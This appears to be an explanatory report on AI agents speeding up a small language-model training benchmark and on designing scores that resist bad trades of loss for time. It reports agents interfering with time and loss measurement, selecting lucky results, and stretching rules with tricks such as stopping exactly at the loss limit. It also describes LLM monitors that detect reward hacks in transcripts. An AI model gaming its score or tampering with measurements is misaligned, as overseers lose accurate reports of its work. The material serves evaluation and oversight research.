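METR's trial, published in July 2026, provides the best evidence about agents rewarded for saving time. METR gave each of six models one run, with up to $10,000, up to five days and continuous access to 32 H100s. The agents started from the speedrun's 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds.

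In early versions of the task, agents tried to interfere with the measurement of time and loss, so METR moved both measurements into files that the agents couldn't edit. A protected program keeps the time, confirms that the model is untrained at the start, and calculates the loss itself from the model's predictions on a fixed validation set. After the trial, METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times and checked its loss statistically.

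This removed all of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, because those agents had only been selecting lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 kept about 1 per cent. METR estimates that each 1 per cent speed-up takes roughly $2,500 of human labour, so the two agents' work was worth about $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. The estimate of human labour is very uncertain because it comes from two interviews and a language model's estimates.

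METR asked the speedrun's maintainer whether he would accept each of the two agents' main changes into the shared code. The table adds a classification of each change by kind of conduct.

| Agent and change | Time saved (%) | Maintainer's view | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8: fix for running out of memory | about 0 | Reject, no impact | Repair |
| Opus 4.8: stop as soon as the loss reaches the limit | 0.55 | Reject, brittle | Rule-stretching |
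| Opus 4.8: 60 fewer scheduled steps, with a larger share on long sequences | 0.6–0.8 | Accept, good | Improvement |
| Opus 4.8: longer attention window at the end | 0.1 | Accept, less general | Improvement |
| Opus 4.8: shorter attention window in the main stage | about 0.6 | Accept, less general | Real trade |
| GPT-5.5: more steps at the final learning rate | 0.1 | Accept, less general | Improvement |
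| GPT-5.5: averaged output-layer weights | 0.5 | Accept, good | Improvement |
| GPT-5.5: some small parameters frozen for the last 40 steps | 0.1–0.2 | Accept, less general | Real trade |
| GPT-5.5: feed-forward layers frozen close to the limit | 0.5 | Reject, brittle | Rule-stretching |
| GPT-5.5: faster data loading | 0.4 | Accept, good | Improvement |

The agents estimated these savings themselves. Their estimates add up to about 1.95 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 1.65 per cent for GPT-5.5, above the 1.5 and 1 per cent that METR confirmed. The optimiser's curse would produce this kind of gap, although some of the savings may also overlap.

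Stopping as soon as the loss reaches the limit can save time without making the model learn any faster. A contestant normally fixes the number of steps in advance. The losses then vary from seed to seed, and with eight runs their mean has to be about 0.0015 nats below 3.28 to pass the speedrun's test. If each run instead continues until its own loss reaches the limit, all the runs end at nearly the same loss and need almost no margin. At the May 2026 rate of conversion between loss and time, a margin of 0.0015 nats corresponds to about 0.65 seconds, or 0.8 per cent of this run, which is enough to account for the whole 0.55 per cent. METR's program also pauses the clock while it checks the loss, so checking often didn't add to the agent's measured times.

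GPT-5.5's code stops updating the feed-forward layers once the loss is within about 0.001 nats of the limit. This trades some of the usefulness of the remaining steps for speed, and it also stretches a rule. The maintainer considered late freezing reasonable in itself but objected that this version was fitted too closely to one loss limit. METR calls both rejected tricks a special case of reward hacking, a term that largely overlaps with specification gaming. Neither involves tampering, because the measured times and losses are correct.

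The real trades are harder to judge because METR doesn't report how much each one changed the loss. Saving 0.6 per cent of the run time, about half a second, is worthwhile if it adds less than roughly 0.0012 nats to the loss. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs. The difference between two eight-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.0007 nats, so even a careful agent would often have misjudged a change close to the break-even point. For the frozen small parameters, the break-even point is only about 0.0003 nats, which is too small for eight runs to detect.

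The maintainer estimated that about 70 per cent of the ideas were acceptable, which agrees with seven of the ten changes in the table. METR puts the acceptable share of the time saved lower, at about 60 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. The agents spent much of their effort on small adjustments. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

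METR left out earlier runs that started from a five-minute record set in November 2024, because Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records, which could have inflated the results. METR found no sign that any model knew about records after the 78th. It could not rule out that developers had trained their models on the speedrun, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it does this.

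Other evaluations also find that agents rarely go beyond tuning. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, the company Intology tested Codex, Claude Code and an agent based on Karpathy's autoresearch, and found that they recovered 9.3 per cent of human progress. They used most of their compute to tune settings. Claude Code and the autoresearch agent discussed changes to the algorithms more often than Codex did, but still tended not to implement them. According to Prime Intellect, the agents had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s, while the human work took five months.

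Anthropic and OpenAI run their own smaller training-speed tests and describe them in system cards, the safety and capability reports released with new models. According to Prime Intellect, Anthropic's agents optimise a model on a machine without GPUs, while OpenAI's work on the wall-clock speedrun for less than a day with a single H100. Prime Intellect describes the tests only briefly and doesn't explain how they, or NanoGPT-Bench, confirm that the loss is preserved.

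### Finding hacks in transcripts

Prime Intellect relied partly on a language model to detect cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such monitors work using HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research, each containing at least one reward hack. A monitor reads the whole transcript and has to identify the exact commands that belong to the hack. This is difficult because the median transcript has 264 commands, of which one is a hack.

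Only 41 of the transcripts contain hacks that agents committed on their own. Agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, so Li and colleagues had a language model insert hacks into another 128 transcripts. Two other models checked that the altered transcripts were consistent, and people settled cases where the models disagreed.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73 per cent of the hacking commands on average, and 70 per cent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Its combined score for the two measures was 65 out of 100. Muse Wonder scored 61, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53. Because HackBench has no transcripts without hacking, these figures don't show how often a monitor would flag an agent that had done nothing wrong.

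A monitor of this quality would probably have detected widespread cheating in Prime Intellect's experiment. If it had an independent 73 per cent chance of catching each hack, it would miss three in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. The chances are probably not independent, however, since a monitor that fails to recognise one kind of hack will probably miss it every time. Its clean reports are therefore strong evidence against frequent, obvious cheating, but weaker evidence against rare or subtle cheating.

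*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took tempting shortcuts in office-like and programming tasks. The share of episodes with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each model had only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so the true rate for a model that measured zero could still be a few per cent. Simple changes to the environment removed about 88 per cent of the exploits without reducing the models' success at the tasks. These rates may not apply to training-speed tasks, where a run takes days and the agent can see its score throughout.

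### How often agents accept bad trades

No study has measured how often AI agents accept bad trades of loss for time. Tests for cheating would not measure this either. Li and colleagues count "cutting compute while still doing the real task" as legitimate work, so a good HackBench monitor should not flag an agent that halves a layer and reports the result honestly, even if the trade is bad.

The training-speed studies don't show how often agents make bad trades of loss for speed. Jin and colleagues count programs that missed the loss limit, but a program can meet the limit and still contain a bad trade if an earlier improvement offset the added loss. METR reports the time that each main change saved but not its effect on loss, and Prime Intellect's agents had no reason to make such trades. The two real trades in METR's list show that agents do propose such changes and that an expert may accept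 them, but not whether either one was worthwhile.

It is also unclear whether agents would do worse than people. In the February 2026 pull request, a human contestant kept a change that looked like a bad trade on the measured figures, and the speedrun's rules gave no reason to remove it. A high rate of bad trades among agents might come from a score that counts only time, subject to a loss limit, which affects people in the same way. Agents differ mainly in how many changes they can test. GPT-5.5 tested 650 variants in five days, so there were far more opportunities for a bad trade to look good by chance than if a person had tried a few dozen ideas.

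## How can a goal be written so that speed does not quietly cost loss?

People and agents tend to keep changes that improve the score, so a developer who wants to avoid bad trades of loss for speed has to make the score account for added loss. The goal can be the least time, the least time under a loss limit, the lowest weighted sum of time and loss, or the best curve of loss against training time. The same change can be an improvement under one of these goals and a step backward under another.

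### Two changes under four goals

Suppose the existing code reaches a loss of 3.275 in 80 seconds, and the loss limit is 3.28. As in the May 2026 speedrun code, lowering the loss near the end of the run takes about 440 seconds of training per nat.

Change A makes the run 1 second faster but adds 0.004 nats to the loss. Undoing that increase would take about 1.8 seconds of extra training, so A is a bad trade. Change B makes the run 1 second slower but lowers the loss by 0.005 nats. Achieving the same reduction with the old code would take about 2.2 seconds of extra training, so B is a good trade. The table shows how each change affects the score, in seconds, compared with the old code, with negative figures indicating an improvement.

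| Goal | Change A | Change B | Change kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least time | −1.0 | +1.0 | A |
| Least time under 3.28, number of steps unchanged | −1.0 | +1.0 | A |
| Least time under 3.28, every version shortened to the limit | +0.8 | −1.2 | B |
| Time plus 440 seconds per nat | +0.8 | −1.2 | B |
| Time plus 100 seconds per nat | −0.6 | +0.5 | A |
| Time–loss curve, read at a loss of 3.275 | +0.8 | −1.2 | B |

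Scoring time alone is safe only for a search that can't remove training steps or parts of the model.

A loss limit doesn't help here if the search compares the runs without adjusting their length, because change A still finishes at 3.279. The result reverses if the search first shortens every version's run until its loss is just at the limit. The old code then takes 77.8 seconds, A takes 78.6 and B takes 76.6. Speedrun contestants make a similar adjustment by hand when they remove steps after lowering the loss. For an automated search, the developer must include it in the acceptance rule. This takes a few extra runs per change, or none if the developer estimates the adjustment from the exchange rate. The search can still exploit lucky runs near the limit and anything that validation loss doesn't measure.

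A weighted sum of time and loss prevents bad trades only if the weight on loss is high enough. Jin and colleagues used the product of step time and loss, which for small changes to an 80-second run is equivalent to a weight of about 24 seconds per nat. This is far below 440, so the search would accept many bad trades. With a weight below about 11, even an untrained model, with a loss of about 10.8, would score better than the 80-second run.

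If the search can change the length of training, the weight also determines how long the model should train. With the power law from earlier and β = 0.28, halving the weight from 440 to 220 seconds per nat would shorten the best run from 80 seconds to about 47. A developer who wants a particular loss is therefore safer setting a limit on loss than guessing a weight.

To compare whole curves, the developer trains each version for several lengths of time, with a learning-rate schedule suited to each length. This can reveal a change that helps short runs but harms long ones. If the curves cross, neither version is better at every length, and someone has to decide which lengths matter. If the search could choose the lengths itself, it would favour those where its change looked best, partly by luck. Comparing curves also takes longer, since eight runs at each of five lengths between 60 and 100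 seconds take about 53 minutes per change, compared with 11 minutes at a single length.

For routine use, a loss limit with adjusted run lengths seems the best of these goals. It gives a single number without requiring anyone to decide how much speed a given increase in loss is worth. The developer can reserve full curves for the few changes that pass.

A contest can also require contestants to report a second measure that doesn't affect the ranking. Karpathy's nanochat contest does this with validation loss because the test score contestants have to beat can be noisy, according to the contributor guide on Mintlify. The guide also rules out code that is "too esoteric or hacky". A person has to judge this, so the rule is harder for a search to optimise against but slower to apply.

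### What the clock counts

All of these goals also need a definition of time. The speedrun originally left the first ten training steps untimed, because GPU code runs slowly until it has warmed up. But the model was learning during those steps, so a search could have exploited the rule by putting far more text into them.

After the 21st record, in early 2025, Jordan replaced the untimed training steps with a separate warm-up on dummy data. The warm-up is still untimed, but it no longer gives the model a head start. Timing the ten real steps added 0.85 seconds to the run.

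Jordan also banned a compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds in the timed run but needed about 25 minutes of untimed compilation. Together, the two changes raised the 21st record's time from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, although the training method was the same.

The banned setting is a bad bargain for someone who trains the model once. But if many runs can share the same compiled code, the time per run is

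T + C/n

where T is the timed run, C is the preparation and n is the number of runs that share it. With C at 25 minutes and a saving of 3 seconds, the setting pays for itself after 500 runs. If a contest used this formula, the organisers would have to fix n, because a contestant could justify almost any preparation by assuming a large enough number of runs. Jordan allows the setting on the track for the larger model, where runs took about 26 minutes when contestants began using it.

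Ordinary compilation is still untimed, and it seems to have become slower. In February 2025 Jordan warned users that the first compilation would take around 5 minutes, for a run of 3 minutes. By late 2025 Jordan put it at around 7 minutes, for a run of 2 minutes and 20 seconds. On these rough figures, the total wait for someone running the code once rose from about 8 minutes to more than 9, even though the official time fell. This matters little to a developer who wants methods for long runs, where a few minutes of compilation are negligible, but it matters to someone who wants this small model quickly.

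Small timing decisions also matter more as the runs get shorter. Three seconds was under 2 per cent of the run at the 21st record, but would be 3.5 per cent of the 1.43-minute record that METR counts as the 77th. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* predicts that kernel warm-up (getting the GPU's routines ready) and data loading will become more important for the same reason, and recommends measuring arithmetic operations and sample efficiency instead of time. Counting operations takes almost no extra compute, and the count doesn't depend on the machine. But minimizing the count could favor operations that GPUs perform slowly, so it works better alongside time than as a replacement for it.

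### Losses from different tokenisers

The definition of loss can cause similar trouble. In January 2025, a run beat the speedrun record by about 13 seconds but broke the rules by changing the tokeniser. The new tokeniser, TokenMonster, made the model smaller while still covering as many bytes of text per token. Jordan explains that the model didn't learn more from the same amount of data.

This may well be a useful way to train a model faster, but a limit in nats per token can't show whether it is. A score in bits per byte can, and both autoresearch and OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest use one.

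Figures in *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) show how much the choice of vocabulary can change the loss per token. The contest's baseline scored 1.2244 bits per byte. With its vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, which average about 2.4 bytes each, that score corresponds to a loss of about 2.04 nats per token. With 8,192 tokens averaging 3.7 bytes, the same score corresponds to 3.14 nats per token. Both losses represent equally good predictions of the text.

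Scoring by bytes adds a source of error, because the code can miscount the bytes. Overcounting them by 1 per cent would improve a score of 1.06 by about 0.01, more than the verified record improved in the contest's last eight days. Contestants who change the tokeniser must therefore prove that their score is correct, and the FAQ on Mintlify warns that mistakes in the byte count will lead to disqualification. Checking the count takes little computing time, but someone has to read the code carefully.

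### Fixing everything except the part under test

The speedrun allows changes to the model, the software and the training optimiser, so a faster time doesn't show which of them improved. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, specifies the model, dataset, loss function, hardware and quality target for each of eight tasks, which include image recognition, speech recognition and translation. Entrants provide only the code that updates the weights, sets up the optimiser, selects the data and chooses the batch size. A search under these rules can't save time by making the model smaller.

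AlgoPerf also limits tuning, because otherwise an entrant could spend weeks finding the best settings for each task and report only the final run. Under one set of rules, each entry gets five trials per task, with settings drawn from a single range that the entrant specifies for all tasks. The organisers take the fastest trial to reach the target, repeat the procedure five times with different seeds, and use the median time. Under the other set, tuning time counts as training time.

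To discourage methods that suit only the published tasks, the organisers also test entries on slightly modified versions of those tasks, for example with a different activation function. An entry that can't train the modified version quickly enough loses its score on the original task.

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. The winner under the five-trial rules, based on an optimiser called Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28 per cent faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of AdamW. It won because it did fairly well on nearly all of the eight tasks, though it was the fastest on only two and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

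The 28 per cent figure depends on how the average treats failures. The calculation treats an entry that misses a target as if it had reached it just after time ran out. Neither the winner nor the baseline reliably reached the target on ResNet, one of the image tasks, so the average counts them as equally fast there. Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that this method penalises failure only weakly. One entry had a valid score on only four of the eight tasks but came third by average speed-up. If average speed-up were the goal, a search could give up on the hard tasks and concentrate on the easy ones.

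The official score is stricter. It is the share of tasks that an entry trains within τ times the fastest entry's time, averaged over all values of τ between 1 and 4. An entry gets no credit for a task if it misses the target. On this score, the entry that came third by average speed-up finished below the baseline.

These safeguards take a lot of compute. Scoring the competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight V100 GPUs, and each entry under the five-trial rules averaged about 3,469 hours. They are also incomplete, because entrants can tune their range of settings on the published tasks before they submit. The modified tasks closely resemble the originals, so a method could pass them and still do badly on a very different model.

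MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark used largely to compare hardware and software systems, goes further and limits how much an entry can gain from better learning. It measures the wall-clock time a system takes to train a model to a set quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Each company repeats the run a fixed number of times, and the result is the average after dropping the highest and lowest times. In one round, the minimum number of runs ranged from 5 to 40, depending on the task, according to Dell Technologies. MLCommons estimates that the averaged results still vary by very roughly 5 per cent for tasks other than imaging.

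If a system reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference code needs with the same settings, MLCommons scales its time up to match the expected number of passes. For example, a 9-minute run that needed 10 per cent fewer passes would count as 10 minutes. According to AMD, companies entering the Llama 3.1 8B task can tune only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the learning-rate warm-up.

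A company that speeds up each step by making the model learn less therefore still has to spend time on the extra steps. But the MLPerf rules that prevent most trades of loss for speed also exclude improvements in sample efficiency. A company that makes the model learn more from each token gets little or no credit, so MLPerf would be a poor way to discover something like Muon.

The quality target can also favour systems that do well only early in training. AMD notes that the 8B task covers an early stage of training, in which the loss falls quickly at first. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in the June 2026 round, Microsoft Azure reached the target for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. That must be only a small part of training such a model, yet one run uses about 965 GPU-hours, and five runs would use nearly 5,000.

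### Requiring a minimum improvement

Parameter Golf fixes the resources and ranks entries by bits per byte on a fixed validation set, where the lowest score wins. Besides the ten-minute limit on training, OpenAI's terms allow a total of 16 megabytes for the training code and the compressed weights. A faster method helps only if the contestant uses the saved time to lower the loss, so a search can't gain anything by making the model worse.

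Contestants must also show statistically that a new record beats the old one by at least 0.005 nats. This encourages them to save up small improvements and submit them together, so readers can't tell which ones helped. If the threshold is in nats per token, a larger vocabulary also makes the required improvement smaller, from about 0.0030 bits per byte with the 1,024-token vocabulary to about 0.0019 with the 8,192-token one.

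The contest guide on Mintlify waives the statistical test for entries that change only how the computer runs the training. The waiver saves contestants up to 20 minutes for each run they would otherwise have to provide, because the rules allow ten minutes for training and ten for evaluation. It also gives them a reason to describe a change as pure engineering when it might affect the loss. The speedrun had a similar waiver when several of its records drifted slightly above the loss limit.

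With training time and file size fixed, contestants found gains in evaluation. The baseline split the validation text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had little context for the tokens at the start of each block. Contestants replaced the blocks with overlapping windows that gave every scored token 960 tokens of context. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this lowered the score by 0.032 without changing the model. That is about a fifth of the contest's total improvement, from 1.2244 to 1.058, but the windows required 16 times as many passes through the model. The separate time limit on evaluation capped how much computation such methods could use.

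Another technique ran some layers several times, which makes the model deeper without storing more weights. This is a sensible design if storage matters most, but the extra computation would make the model slower to use.

Rules like these also need enforcement. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* says the organisers reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard themselves. They received more than 2,000 submissions, sometimes hundreds in a day, and built an AI-based tool to pick out those that needed human review. When an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other contestants' agents sometimes copied its method and built on it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar left 48 scores out of their analysis because they suspected validation data had leaked into the models.

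### Taking accepted changes out again

Even a carefully written goal will allow some useless changes, and a useful change can become useless after later ones. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found signs of this when they compared submissions with and without each technique. Submissions using a compression method called GPTQ scored 0.155 bits per byte better on average across the whole contest, but very slightly worse among the 429 strongest submissions. Much of the apparent benefit came from the many other improvements contestants had already made by the time GPTQ became common. The clearest exception was blending in predictions from a table of short word sequences, which had an advantage of 0.080 bits per byte even among the strongest submissions.

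These comparisons still can't isolate the effect of one technique, because contestants usually changed several things at once. Paudel and Sheshappanavar point out that this would require running the same submission with and without the technique. A periodic removal test does this for every change a search has accepted:

1. Train the current code several times.
2. Take out one accepted change, leave the others in place, and train again on the same number of seeds.
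3. Compare the two versions at equal loss, using the exchange rate or adjusted run lengths.
4. Put the change back and repeat for each of the others.
5. Remove the change that does the most harm, confirm the result on fresh seeds, and test the remaining changes again.

The comparison at equal loss repeats the test that each change should have passed when it was added, this time on the current code.

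Prime Intellect gained about 20 steps, or 0.7 per cent of the run, from its thorough round of removal tests in May 2026. The agent also retuned some settings during that round, so the removals may not account for the whole gain. If the removal runs were of average length, together they used about 700 of the experiment's 14,000 GPU-hours.

Suppose an 80-second speedrun has 20 accepted changes. Running the full code eight times, then eight times with each change removed in turn, would take about 3.7 hours. Seed noise would give each comparison a standard error equivalent to about 0.3 seconds of training, so the test could detect a change that wastes a full second but would often miss one that wastes a tenth of a second.

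Removing changes one at a time can also mislead. If two changes have the same effect, a developer can safely remove either one but not both. Other changes may help only in combination, so the developer may have to remove two together to find that neither is needed. Testing every combination of 20 changes would take over a million comparisons, so the developer has to choose which to try.

An agent could protect a useless change from removal by recording it and a useful one as a single change. A reviewer can prevent this by splitting the code into smaller parts before the test. Splitting the code helps less when the score is badly chosen. If the removal test scores only time, change A will stay, because removing it makes the run a second slower.
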